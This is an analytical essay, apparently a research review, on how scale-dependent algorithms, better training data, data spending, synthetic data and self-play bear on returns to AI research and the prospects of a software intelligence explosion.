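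Mixture-of-experts models may be a third large change whose gain depends on scale. Gundlach and colleagues assumed a constant gain of 2 for them because published comparisons were hard to interpret. Forethought points to two scaling studies of these models. One found a gain of 7 at 10^22 operations and the other a gain of 20 at 10^20, and in both the gain keeps growing with compute. Replacing the 2 with a 7 would raise the total gain for 2023 from 3,360 to about 11,800, and the scale-dependent share from 88% to 97%.

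The disagreement may arise partly because these models need more data. A commenter on *On the origins of algorithmic progress in AI*, a LessWrong post about the paper, cited figures from another scaling study. In those figures, a model that uses one in eight of its sub-networks at a time gains a factor of 3 but needs 3 times as much text for each parameter in use. For a model that uses one in 32, both factors are 6. A comparison that gives both kinds of model the same amount of text would therefore underestimate the gain, and a developer with little data could not obtain all of it.

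### What a larger stock of chips might make possible

Readers of the same post drew opposite conclusions about a software intelligence explosion. One thought the paper implied an explosion was unlikely, or would at least be slow. Another replied that if two changes had produced 91% of progress, nobody could know what a third change would do.

Forethought develops the second view by supposing that each level of training compute has its own pool of useful algorithms, which only become worth using once training runs reach that level. When AI systems take over research, they will have far more compute than the researchers who found the Transformer. They could explore a pool that people have barely begun to search, even if the stock of chips stops growing. An explosion that began with training runs of 10^32 operations might draw on algorithms that are useless at 10^27.

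Larger runs would also make good algorithms easier to recognise. If nobody had invented the Transformer, even a badly built one would now beat an LSTM by perhaps 100-fold, compared with 1,000-fold for a well-built one. Researchers would need less skill to notice the advantage than they did in 2017.

Nobody has evidence about what an unexplored pool contains, so this argument mainly adds uncertainty about r. That can still raise the probability of an explosion. Suppose the best guess for r at constant compute is 0.5, with about a two-thirds chance that the true value lies within a factor of two. The probability that r is above 1 is then about 16%. If the two-thirds range widens to a factor of four, with the same best guess, the probability rises to 31%. If the best guess is above 1, the extra uncertainty lowers the probability instead.

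The pool of algorithms available at a fixed level of compute is also finite. AI researchers would find the best ones first, and β would rise as they used up the pool. How far software efficiency could increase before the pool ran out depends on its size, but the past record covers only periods when growing compute kept replacing one pool with another.

Scale dependence also affects proposals to limit AI by capping training runs. Forethought discusses a proposal to cap runs at 10^24 operations, which assumes that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. After five years at that rate, a run at the cap could achieve what would have taken 243 times as much compute at the start. At 1.6-fold a year, the multiple would be only about 10, and there would be less need to restrict algorithmic research in addition to capping training runs.

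### Reinforcement learning

All the experiments on scale dependence concern pretraining, but much recent progress has come from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems with checkable answers. Developers train reasoning models this way, and Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the switch to these models was worth as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. Nobody has measured how that gain changes with scale.

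Forethought thinks the gain from reinforcement learning probably grows with training scale. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever the model did when it succeeded, so the model has to succeed sometimes. A model that solves a problem once in ten attempts will give about six correct answers in 64 tries. One that solves it once in 100,000 attempts will almost certainly give none, and so learn nothing from that problem. Several studies also found that small models stop improving sooner and at a lower level than larger ones.

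The question would be difficult to settle by experiment. Reinforcement learning may be valuable mainly because it helps models with tasks unlike those they practised, and researchers have no agreed way to measure that benefit. Reinforcement learning also comes after several other stages of training, and differences in any of those stages could affect the result.

Even clear evidence that larger models benefit more would not settle what happens when the number of chips is fixed. If reinforcement learning needs a capable starting model, better pretraining algorithms could supply one without more compute, and the gain could keep growing. But reinforcement learning may instead need ever more practice attempts, which would compete for chips with experiments and AI researchers. In an essay for Epoch AI, Ho notes that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training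 compute. Scale dependence alone can't easily explain this, and Ho thinks better data is the more likely cause.

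## How much of measured software progress is better data

Better data counts as software progress because researchers estimate how much a model should have gained from extra training compute and attribute the rest of its improvement to software. *Algorithmic progress in language models*, the study behind the 22,000-fold estimate, did this with more than 200 test results from 2012 to 2023. If a developer uses 4 times last year's compute to train a model that would have required 40 times last year's compute with last year's methods, software efficiency has risen tenfold, whether the cause was a new architecture or better training data.

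This remainder includes many changes to data. A developer can filter out web pages that teach a model little, or have an existing model write synthetic text, such as clearer explanations of the same material. For reinforcement learning, it can buy practice environments, such as a copy of a shopping website where a model learns to place orders. Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, a page that tracks efficiency gains, lists data quality alongside algorithms and training techniques.

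Distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a large one, can appear to produce especially large gains. In the essay for Epoch AI, Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the abilities of an early language model called BERT and needed only 3% of its training compute. That looks like a 33-fold gain, but it leaves out the compute used to train BERT. Training both models would take 103% of BERT's training compute. Ho adds that distillation does not help a developer reach capabilities beyond those of the large model. It could still provide many more AI researchers of an existing standard, because small models need less compute to run.

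*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* attributes most of the fall in the cost of running models to distillation. Gains in training efficiency are harder to explain by distillation. One reply, *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, compares families of open models and finds a gain of more than tenfold on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning, without distillation or synthetic data. Better selection of ordinary text is still a possible cause of that gain.

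### The argument that most progress is data progress

The best argument Ho knows of for the importance of data comes from Beren Millidge, who argued in 2025 that forecasters should treat data as a third source of AI progress, alongside compute and algorithms. Millidge thinks a large part of what they call algorithmic progress comes from improvements in data.

As one example, Millidge compares two open models, Llama 2 from 2023 and Qwen3 from 2025. Their architectures and training methods are nearly identical, but Qwen3 performs far better. A developer using Llama 2's kind of data would need orders of magnitude more compute to match Qwen3, even with an unlimited supply of that data. Millidge attributes almost all of the difference to Qwen3's training data, which is larger and much closer to the tasks developers care about. It includes a lot of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice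 questions.

Millidge bases this judgement on experience in the field rather than detailed measurements, and allows for exceptions such as the switch to reinforcement learning. If Millidge is right, benchmarks may also exaggerate progress. Llama 2 probably knows more than Qwen3 about obscure forum posts from 2008, but benchmarks don't test that knowledge. If data makes models better mainly at what developers measure, software efficiency on benchmarks will rise faster than models' ability to do research, which is what matters for the feedback loop.

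The first version of the paper by Gundlach and colleagues explained 6,930-fold of the 22,000-fold gain without any contribution from data. The remaining factor of 3 is weak evidence of data's share of progress in capabilities, because both totals are based on how well models predict text, whereas data designed to teach particular tasks should mostly improve performance on those tasks. One commenter observed that a naive reader would conclude that data had contributed at most this factor of 3 in 11 years. A co-author replied that the paper doesn't claim that data fills the gap, or that better data explains the wider improvement in capabilities.

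### Old and new methods on old and new data

Millidge suggested a direct test: training old and new designs on old and new data with the same compute. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and a co-author, Han, published such a test in September 2026. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose a published recipe for training a language model and a public collection of text, or corpus. The recipes ran from GPT-2 to OLMo-2 and covered architecture, optimiser and training settings. The earliest corpus, OpenWebText, has about 9 billion tokens (words or parts of words) from pages that Reddit users had recommended. The latest, UltraFineWeb, is a far larger selection from the web. Researchers choose pages for corpora like UltraFineWeb by training a classifier to predict which text will improve a model.

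Patel and Han trained models at five compute budgets, from 10^17 to 10^19 operations, and looked for the best balance between model size and amount of text at each budget. Because loss on different corpora is not comparable, they scored the models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice benchmarks. They then calculated how much less compute a newer recipe or corpus needed to reach the same score.

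| What changed between 2019 and 2025 | Gain per year | Gain over six years |
|---|---|---|
| Recipe only | 1.24 (1.19–1.29) | 3.7 |
| Data only | 1.51 (1.45–1.57) | 12.0 |
| Both | 1.57 (1.49–1.65) | about 15 |

The separate gains are equivalent to 3.6 doublings of efficiency from data and 1.9 from recipes, so data accounts for about two-thirds of their sum. Gundlach's rough figures for NanoGPT are a 30-fold gain from methods and a further tenfold gain from data, so data accounts for about 40% of the doublings. The two estimates use different measures of performance.

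Efficiency rose by only 57% a year in the experiment, much less than the threefold yearly gain in many earlier estimates. Patel and Han offer several reasons for the gap. Some innovations help only in large models or with long texts, and their measure leaves out better tokenizers and reductions in the cost of running models. They also had limited compute for tuning each recipe, so they think their ranges understate the uncertainty about the recipes.

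They warn against concluding that work on models mattered little. In their view, its main contribution was to make larger training runs possible, since training often becomes unstable or runs out of memory as models grow. An experiment at 10^19 operations does not measure a recipe's benefit in preventing failures that occur only in much larger runs.

The result also depends on the benchmarks. The Pile, a corpus that includes medical papers, legal opinions and computer code, did much worse than the older OpenWebText, probably because OLMES mostly tests knowledge of ordinary English prose. A programming test might have reversed the order. Patel and Han did not study synthetic text, material from paid experts or reinforcement learning, which they say produced much of the previous two years' progress. Data's share of recent progress could therefore be higher or lower than two-thirds.

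### Do better data and better algorithms need each other?

If new algorithms worked well only with new data, improving both would bring a larger gain than multiplying the separate gains. Patel and Han looked for such effects by training all 49 combinations of recipe and corpus with about 3 × 10^18 operations. They then fitted a simple formula:

score = average + effect of recipe + effect of corpus

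This formula explains 88% of the variance in scores. The remaining 12% includes random variation and any interaction between recipes and corpora, which are hard to separate because each combination had only one training run. Patel and Han conclude that the gains from recipes and corpora are mostly independent.

The table gives a reason to doubt that the gains from the newest recipe and the new data are fully independent. If they were, the joint gain would be about 44 (3.7 times 12.0), but it is only about 15. If both separate gains start from the 2019 baseline, the newest recipe gives a 3.7-fold gain with the old data and only about a 1.25-fold gain with the new. The two seem to overlap rather than need each other. They could be solving some of the same problems, for example if a better optimiser mostly helps a model learn from messy text.

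The overlap might also be partly an artefact. If the ranges in the table are one standard deviation on each side and the errors are independent, the shortfall is a little over two standard errors, and the true errors are probably larger. Converting scores into compute can also distort the comparison, because one benchmark point may correspond to more compute at some levels than at others. But the 88% figure does not rule out an overlap, because it describes the fit across all 49 combinations, and a shortfall among the few newest ones would barely affect it.

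If recipes and data are roughly independent, progress in one can continue when the other stalls. Without better data, better recipes would have raised efficiency by 24% a year instead of 57%, roughly halving the growth rate. But the experiment combined existing recipes and corpora, so it did not test whether researchers needed good data to discover good algorithms. Recipes and data also probably depend on each other more outside the experiment. Mixture-of-experts models need more text to achieve their full gain, and reinforcement learning needs both a method and a supply of problems with checkable answers.

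### Filtering matters less in larger training runs

Most of the corpora that Patel and Han tested are selections from Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages. Careful selection helps small models because they have little capacity to spare for low-quality text. Patel and Han suspect that large models can learn from nearly all text, and that strict filtering harms them by leaving so little that they have to train on it dozens of times.

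Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, tested how filtering affects models of different sizes. They took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and applied five standard filters, which each kept between 2% and 50% of it. They trained models on the full sample and on each filtered version, going through the text repeatedly, and measured the loss on three other collections of text. The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, had a lower loss with most of the filters than with none. Models with at least 330 million parameters eventually reached a lower loss on the unfiltered sample than on any of the filtered versions.

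Mohri and colleagues found that adding web pages with their words shuffled made small models worse, but a model with 330 million parameters eventually did better than it had without them. A page that contains "France", "Paris" and "capital" in the wrong order still shows that the words are related. False statements would be more harmful, though the researchers found few in a small check of pages on subjects such as astronomy and genetics.

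The larger a collection of text is, the more compute it takes before filtering stops helping. For a model with a billion parameters, training on unfiltered text beat training on text selected by a standard filter after about one pass through a sample of 670 million tokens, but took about ten passes with a sample of 10 billion. Mohri and colleagues extrapolated this pattern to 240 trillion tokens of Common Crawl and predicted that using no filter would become best at around 10^30 operations. That is about 2,000 times their figure for the largest current pretraining runs, and they cite a forecast that training runs will reach 10^29 operations by 2030. The prediction is uncertain because the full collection is 24,000 times as large as the largest sample they tested.

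Filtering therefore remains useful for now. *TBDFiltering* (2026) reports that models trained on 172 billion filtered tokens did significantly better on eight common tasks than models trained on a random selection. But the benefit probably shrinks as training runs grow, so the gain from data may be smaller in frontier models than the 12-fold gain in small models.

Unlike the gains from scale-dependent algorithms, the value of a good data filter does not depend on ever larger training runs. In the essay for Epoch AI, Ho suggests more broadly that limits on training compute may matter less for progress that comes from data, and that better practice environments alone could conceivably be enough for a software intelligence explosion. Ho does not know how likely that is, and data improvements may also depend on scale.

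### Spending on data as a missing input

Companies pay for much of their better data. *Feeding the machine*, a feature article on the data industry, gives rough estimates from investors and insiders that AI companies spent over $10 billion on data in 2025, with about five companies doing most of the spending. Slator's *An Inside Look at the USD 9 Billion Market* puts purchases from outside suppliers at $9.3 billion in 2026. The six largest Chinese AI developers spend about $500 million a year with American suppliers, according to a Forbes report cited in EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026).

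Much of this money pays for expert labour. The supplier Mercor recruits doctors, lawyers and scientists to write difficult problems and correct models' answers. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was $614 million. About 91% of that came from developers of foundation models, and roughly two-thirds went to these contractors. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026) reports these figures from a financial document that The Information obtained.

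The usual estimates of r credit the work of these outside experts to the companies' own staff and chips. Adding data to the growth-accounting formula corrects this. If D is the quantity of data a company obtains and δ is its share of research spending, then:

r = growth of A / [(1 − δ) × growth of other inputs + δ × growth of D]

In the OpenAI calculation, the other inputs grew 3.2-fold a year, or 1.15 in natural logarithms. Including data lowers r if data grew faster than this and raises r if it grew more slowly. Either way, labour's weight falls from 0.33 to 0.33 × (1 − δ).

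The share δ is hard to estimate. By late 2025, Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on practice environments within a year, according to a report cited in Epoch AI's guide to the subject. Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* (2026), drawing on the company's prospectus, reports total compute and infrastructure costs of $7.33 billion for 2025. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) puts these costs at $2.33 billion for the first half of 2025 and $8.95 billion for the first half of 2026. These figures imply costs of about $14 billion for the year to June 2026, so $1 billion for environments would be about 7% of the total.

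That comparison understates δ, because the $14 billion includes compute that serves customers and the $1 billion leaves out other kinds of data. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research compute in 2025. If five companies split $10 billion of data spending equally, each spent $2 billion, about half that amount. *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs* estimates that human data costs more than compute in the later stages of training. With salaries included, a share of 10% to 30% seems plausible, and 40% would be high.

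Estimates of growth vary even more. Slator expects the market to grow by 18% a year, whereas Millidge guessed that spending on data was growing as fast as spending on compute, or three- to fourfold a year. *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, in Dagens PS, reports that Mercor's annualized revenue doubled from $1 billion to $2 billion in four months, though a single supplier can grow by taking customers from others. The table repeats the OpenAI calculation with a slow and a fast growth rate. "Labour only" is the return when neither compute nor purchased data grows.

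| Data's share of spending (δ) | r, data grows 18% a year | Labour only | r, data grows 3.5-fold a year | Labour only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.96 | 0.32 | 0.96 | 0.32 |
| 10% | 1.04 | 0.31 | 0.95 | 0.28 |
| 20% | 1.15 | 0.30 | 0.94 | 0.25 |
| 40% | 1.45 | 0.29 | 0.92 | 0.18 |

The return to labour alone falls in every row of the table, even though r rises above 1 when data grows slowly. An r above 1 could look like evidence for an explosion. If software efficiency grew tenfold a year instead of threefold, every return in the table would roughly double, but the return to labour alone would still be below 1.

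More recent growth rates give a similar result. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that spending on compute is rising fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, and *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* puts staff growth at 2.4-fold and twofold, respectively. With the same weights, including data would lower r only if data grew more than 3.4-fold a year at Anthropic or 2.6-fold at OpenAI.

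Spending is also an imperfect measure of the quantity of data. Mercor pays its experts $111 an hour on average, compared with an industry average of $31 for people who train AI, so a company that switches to experts gets fewer hours for its money. Each hour may be worth more, but nobody has a good measure of how much more. Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, who has an interest in describing demand as strong, says that AI companies want three to four times as much expert work as Mercor can supply. If he is right, they would gain more from an extra dollar of expert data than from an extra dollar of compute, and data's true weight is higher than its share of spending.

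A forecaster can avoid the problem by leaving data out of both sides of the calculation. If data accounted for two-thirds of software progress at the frontier, as in Patel and Han's small models, algorithms alone would have improved at about 0.38 a year in the OpenAI example instead of 1.1. The return would then be about 0.33 with compute growing and 0.11 with compute fixed. These low figures apply to a future in which AI researchers improve algorithms but not data.

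### Data research that AI systems could do

Automated researchers might improve data too. Patel and Han report a comment by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, that many past improvements in pretraining data look like ones automated researchers could find by experiment. They could train models on different selections of text, see which selections work best and repeat. Data might then improve much faster once AI systems do the research. Such gains are returns to cognitive labour and experiment compute, so an estimate that treats all data as a purchased input would understate what automated researchers could achieve.

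Such experiments can be small. One frontier pretraining run of 5 × 10^26 operations uses as much compute as 50 million of Patel and Han's largest runs. AI systems also do some of the judging already, since *TBDFiltering* uses a language model to rate the quality of web pages.

Small experiments can be misleading. In tests by Mohri and colleagues, using no filter went from the worst choice to the best as compute increased. But the reversal followed a regular pattern, so AI researchers might be able to predict it from a series of small runs. The finite stock of text is a harder limit on data selection. As Patel and Han put it, people are not generating another internet, and the gains from choosing better parts of the existing one are limited.

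An AI system could compare a thousand selections from Common Crawl without human help, but to test whether a model learns from new expert data, such as medical cases, it first needs the data. Companies currently pay doctors to write these cases.

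## When AI systems must produce their own training data

Doctors can write useful medical training cases only while they have knowledge the model lacks. Once AI systems surpass human experts, better data will have to come mostly from the systems themselves. Ordinary text is also running short. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha et al., 2025) cites estimates that each year web text grows by 3% while pretraining compute grows fourfold.

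### Why compute buys less when data is fixed

A scaling law from the Chinchilla study separates the effects of model size and data:

loss = floor + a × N^(−m) + b × D^(−n)

N is the number of parameters in the model, and D is the number of tokens it trains on. The term with N is the added error from a model that is too small, and the term with D is the added error from too little data. Researchers estimate the constants a, b, m and n from many small training runs. Training takes about 6 × N × D operations.

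Suppose m and n are both 0.3 and each term starts at 0.2 (invented values). The table shows the loss above the floor as compute grows:

| Training compute | Data grows with the model | Data stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 100 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 10,000 | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| unlimited | 0 | 0.20 |

With fixed data, the first hundredfold increase in compute brings most of the possible gain, and the next hundredfold lowers the loss by only 0.04. Better algorithms that only save compute run into the same limit. With such algorithms, a thousandfold rise in software efficiency would require about 32 times as much text to keep model size and data in balance. An algorithm that lowers b by helping the model learn more from each token relaxes the limit. Compute-equivalent gain includes both kinds of improvement without separating them, so a value of r measured while data was growing may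 be too high for a period when data is not growing.

### Training on the same text again

The simplest response to a shortage of text is to use it more than once. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) found that this helps, contrary to earlier advice, but with diminishing returns. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, explain the formula from that study, which replaces D with:

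effective data = U × [1 + R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))]

U is the number of different tokens, R is the number of passes through them after the first, and R* is a fitted constant. If R* were 15 (a value invented for illustration), four passes in total would be worth as much as one pass through 3.7 times as much different text, and 16 passes would be worth 10.5 times as much. No number of passes would be worth more than 16 times as much.

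Repetition can do harm in practice, which this formula does not allow for. A model that sees the same text too often overfits, meaning that it memorises the text instead of learning general patterns. Lovelace and colleagues trained hundreds of models and found that each extra pass did more damage than the one before, especially in large models with little text. The simplest version of their law adds a penalty of P × R × N/U to the loss, where P is a constant. For 500 million tokens and 2 × 10^19 operations, the older formula favours a model with 950 million parameters and seven passes. The new law favours 2.2 billion parameters and three passes, which reduced perplexity from 19.3 to 17.7.

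Kim and colleagues studied how low a model's loss could get with unlimited compute but only 200 million tokens of text. Using standard methods, they could not get the loss below 3.75, however large the model. With much stronger weight decay, which keeps a model's parameters small and so discourages memorising, the loss approached 3.43 as models grew. It approached 3.17 when they also averaged the predictions of many separately trained models (ensembling). Standard methods would need 5.17 times as much text to do as well.

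That figure assumes infinitely many models of infinite size. The best ensemble actually trained had five models with 1.4 billion parameters each, and it was as effective as having 3.75 times as much text. Each model was 140 times as large as Chinchilla's rule suggests for so little data. If each made 16 passes over the data, as the paper's rule of thumb implies, the ensemble used about 11,000 times the compute of one pass by a single model of the suggested size.

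Replacing text with compute therefore takes a lot of compute, but adding more can keep lowering the loss. Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, found that with the recipe from Lovelace and colleagues, the loss on 100 million tokens falls to a minimum of 3.35 at about 10^19 operations and then rises. By adjusting weight decay and learning rate to the size of each run and adding ensembles, they reduced the loss to 3.27 with the same compute and to less than 3.20 with ten times as much.

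If compute quadruples every year, in line with recent growth, balanced training needs twice as much text every year. A fivefold gain in data efficiency would then make up for only about two and a half years without growth in the text supply.

### What a model can learn from its own output

Kim and colleagues trained a new model (the student) on a mixture of real text and text generated by another model of the same size (the teacher), and the student outperformed the teacher. The synthetic text added no facts about the world, but it helped the student learn more from the real text. One theory is that the student in effect averages what it learns from the data with what its teacher learned, as a small ensemble would.

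Other methods add information from outside the model, usually by checking its work. The table compares the four main ways of making data:

| Method | What is new in the data | Main use of compute | Common failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing existing text | New wording, and whatever the rewriting model knows | Writing the new versions | Gains level off, and text becomes less varied |
| Distilling longer thinking | Conclusions that follow from what the model already knows | Long reasoning about each answer | Mistakes become training data |
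| Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | The result of each check | Many attempts at each task | The model always or never succeeds |
| Self-play | Tasks invented by the model, and the results of any checks | Inventing, rating and attempting tasks | Tasks become invalid, repetitive or pointlessly complicated |

### Rephrasing and model collapse

In a Meta study, *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 language models on different mixtures of web pages and synthetic text. Training on rephrased pages alone was no better than training on the originals. But with larger amounts of data, models trained on one-third rephrased and two-thirds original text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times as fast as models trained on web text alone. Models trained only on newly written "textbooks" did notably worse than those trained on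 web text.

Two of their results are discouraging for a feedback loop. Models with more than about 8 billion parameters did not write better training text than models of that size, and synthetic text tended to help large models less than small ones. *BeyondWeb* (2025), a paper from a data vendor, reports more encouraging results on scale. Its synthetic text beat the strongest rival collection by 3.1, 2.0 and 2.6 percentage points for models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, respectively.

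Rewriting the same pages repeatedly brings limited gains. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) had a model with 8 billion parameters rewrite each of 164,000 web documents up to 32 times. Adding the rewrites helped as much as having 1.48 times as much real text, but the gain had almost stopped growing by 32 rewrites. Joining all versions of a document into one long text raised the figure to 1.64 times. Inserting passages of reasoning that explain how each part of a document leads to the next raised it to 1.80 times, with less sign of levelling off.

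Writing the 32 versions took about 6 × 10^19 operations, at two operations per parameter for each token. That is roughly 160 times the compute needed to train the experiment's small model once on the original text. The rewriting model was also trained on far more text than the 200 million tokens in the experiment, so some of the gain may have come from that extra text. Kim and colleagues expect the method to work without such help, given enough compute, but they have not shown this.

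Models can degrade when they are trained on model-written text for many generations, a process known as model collapse. Rare words, facts and styles appear less often in each generation's output, so the next generation has less chance to learn them. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, trained two 7-billion-parameter models on their own output for ten generations in English, German and Turkish. The models' ability to combine familiar parts systematically improved at first and then declined. Selecting outputs that worked for a task prevented the decline, but selecting them at random did not.

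Kang and colleagues found signs of model collapse when training on synthetic textbook-style data but not on rephrased pages, though they trained for only one generation. Developers can avoid much of the problem by keeping real text in their training data. This works less well for skills that no one has written about.

### Distilling longer thinking

A model can often answer a question better if it reasons for longer or tries several times. Developers can then train the next model to give the improved answer directly. In a simple version of this, Kim and colleagues (2025) used an ensemble of eight models to produce better text than any one of them could, then trained a single small model on that text. The small model kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage and needed only an eighth of the compute to run.

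Training a model on its own answers works as long as extra thinking leads to better answers. Suppose a question has two possible answers and a model picks the right one 60% of the time. The majority answer from 25 independent attempts is right about 85% of the time, so training on majority answers should help. If the model is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 15% of the time, and the same training makes the model wrong more often.

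Systems that set themselves increasingly hard questions run into this problem. *AERO* (2026) found that the accuracy of majority-vote answers fell to 35% over five rounds of self-training as the questions became harder. Answers were more accurate when the model looked for errors in its own reasoning than when it used voting, but their accuracy also declined.

### Practice with checkable answers

When something else can check a model's answers, reinforcement learning uses those checks instead of the model's own evaluation. A computer can run a program to see whether it works, and software such as Lean can check every step of a mathematical proof. Each result is new information, because the model could not have predicted it with certainty.

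The amount of information each check provides depends on the difficulty of the task. If the model succeeds half of the time, each check provides one bit, the most a yes-or-no result can give. If it succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, each check provides about 0.011 bits on average, so the model needs almost 90 times as many attempts to get the same amount of information.

A model can also use up a fixed set of tasks, because it learns nothing more from a problem it always solves. New tasks currently come largely from experts. Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs builds practice environments for AI developers, says in Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* that a shortage of experts limits this work. For tasks that teach models to resist malicious instructions, for example, the company needs people who are very good at attacking AI systems, and only a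 limited number are available to hire.

### Self-play without outside data

In self-play, the model invents tasks and solves them. In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a model wrote short programs and then predicted a program's output, found an input that would produce a given output, or reconstructed the program from examples. Running the programs in Python supplied the correct results. The model earned a reward for inventing tasks that it could solve sometimes but not always.

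Average scores in coding and mathematics rose by 5.7 points for a 3-billion-parameter model, 10.2 for a 7-billion-parameter model and 13.2 for a 14-billion-parameter model. Two 7-billion-parameter models improved in mathematics by 10.9 and 15.2 points, although they had practised only on programs. The experiment used no outside tasks or answers, but the models had already learned from a great deal of human text and code.

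Self-play can do lasting damage without an outside check. In *Questioning the Questions*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) examined R-Zero, a method in which one copy of a model writes mathematical questions and another learns from majority answers. The average score rose from 46.2 to 49.1 by the third round, but after ten rounds it was 11.6 points below where it had started.

Much of the trouble came from the questions. In the first round, 76.5% of them were valid, but by the fifth only 39.5% were, because many had missing conditions or contradicted themselves. R-Zero keeps questions on which the answers partly disagree, since these should be neither too easy nor too hard. But badly posed questions also cause disagreement, so filtering lowered the share of valid questions, to 28% in the fifth round. The questions were also repetitive, with three types making up 59.5% of a sample.

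Li and colleagues tested whether invalid questions were a cause of the decline by training one model on 1,273 questions, 507 of them invalid, and another on the same set with those 507 repaired. The first model finished with a score of 46.5 and the second with 49.9. They then designed a version of self-play that rejects invalid and repetitive questions. The model trained this way was still improving after ten rounds, when it scored 5.75 points above the starting model. The method was not fully self-sufficient, however, because it learned to recognise invalid questions from examples provided by a stronger outside model.

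In *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) found an early sign of such declines. After each round of R-Zero, they trained a small model on that round's data and measured how much harder the next round's data was for it to predict. By the third round the difference had fallen to zero, which suggests that the latest data contained nothing new. Accuracy peaked one round later and ended lower after 15 rounds. The measure doesn't show whether new data is useful, since random characters would also be hard to predict.

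### Whether the gains level off

Self-play can stall even with a perfect checker. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested self-play on 3,323 mathematical statements to prove in Lean. Ordinary reinforcement learning never solved 1,346 of them. In the paper's method, one copy of a model invents easier problems related to the unsolved ones, another tries to prove them, and a third rates how relevant and natural the invented problems are.

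After 6.3 million attempted proofs, a 7-billion-parameter model had solved more problems than a 671-billion-parameter model could solve with four attempts at each. Without ratings of the invented problems, over 80% of them eventually had conclusions made up of statements joined by "or". These problems were hard enough to earn a reward but did little to help with the original problems. If the inventing model stopped learning, the solver soon mastered every problem that model could invent.

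The improved method still levels off. Bailey and colleagues fitted a curve to its progress and estimated that it would eventually solve 67.1% of the problems, compared with 65.5% without the ratings. Both figures were well above that for ordinary reinforcement learning. Chen and Li (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, show mathematically that the number of proved theorems can grow exponentially if theorems are well connected, meaning that proving some brings many others within reach. Whether real mathematics or AI research is connected enough has to be tested empirically.

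Results from other fields are mixed. *Dr. Zero* (2026), which trains AI systems to search for information, gained little or nothing after its second round. *MM-Zero* (2026) raised a model's score on visual mathematics from 50.7% to 54.1% in three rounds. Average accuracy was still rising after five rounds, though that may be too few to reveal a decline like R-Zero's. In *RemoteZero* (2026), a system that reasons about geographical images had nearly stopped improving after six rounds on a fixed set of queries. It kept improving when the number of queries doubled at each stage, so the fixed supply of data seems to have caused the plateau.

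These plateaus do not show that a software intelligence explosion would stall. Each experiment starts with one model and keeps the learning algorithm fixed, so it measures how much one algorithm can improve one model. In an explosion, the models and the algorithms would both keep improving. The return to research effort depends on whether useful data becomes harder to make as they improve.

### Davidson's argument

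In a 2026 essay for Forethought, Davidson divides possible data shortages into three kinds. A developer may need more data of the kind it already has (quantity), better examples of the same skills (quality), or examples of skills the data lacks altogether (coverage).

Davidson does not expect the quantity of data to be a problem. Software progress means getting the same capabilities from less compute and less data, and researchers can use the same data in many experiments. With fixed training compute, a developer could not train on ever more data anyway. The first of these reasons relies on algorithms that save data as well as compute, and Davidson acknowledges that it is unclear how much less data language models now need to learn the same things.

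Quality is a bigger concern, especially if better data produced much of past software progress. Davidson calls the best data that developers can easily get from human experts and the things people have built the "human-quality ceiling". Filtering removes text far below this ceiling, and hiring experts adds data close to it. For example, OpenAI reportedly paid more than 100 former investment bankers about $150 an hour to build financial models that its systems could learn from.

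Above the ceiling, AI systems would have to create better data than any that exists. Davidson thinks they could, because it is often easier to set a difficult problem and check the answer than to solve it. Human experts already build tasks they could not complete themselves. But creating such data would be harder than collecting data from people, and progress would slow when AI systems passed the ceiling. In some areas, data may already be close to the ceiling without any sign of a slowdown, which would suggest the effect is small.

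The coverage problem comes from AI systems' poor sample efficiency. Davidson estimates that language models learn from 100,000 to a million times as many tokens as a person ever processes. Models understand the Transformer well because people have written millions of articles, tutorials and programs about it. If AI systems invent a replacement, no such collection will exist, and a few papers will not be enough for them to understand it as well. AI systems may therefore match human researchers on existing techniques but fall behind them on techniques that the AI systems invent.

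Davidson calls this the "paradigm tax". AI systems could deal with it by writing a large and varied set of examples for each new technique, or by finding algorithms that learn from fewer examples. The tax no longer applies once AI systems learn as efficiently as people.

Davidson argues that neither problem would stop progress from accelerating, because each makes every step harder "by roughly the same amount". Suppose AI systems would take 4 months to go from human level to somewhat above it, and 1 more month to reach superintelligence. With a data shortage, these steps might take 6 months and 1.5 months. Davidson would be surprised if such shortages made an intelligence explosion take more than twice as long.

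### Constant and rising handicaps

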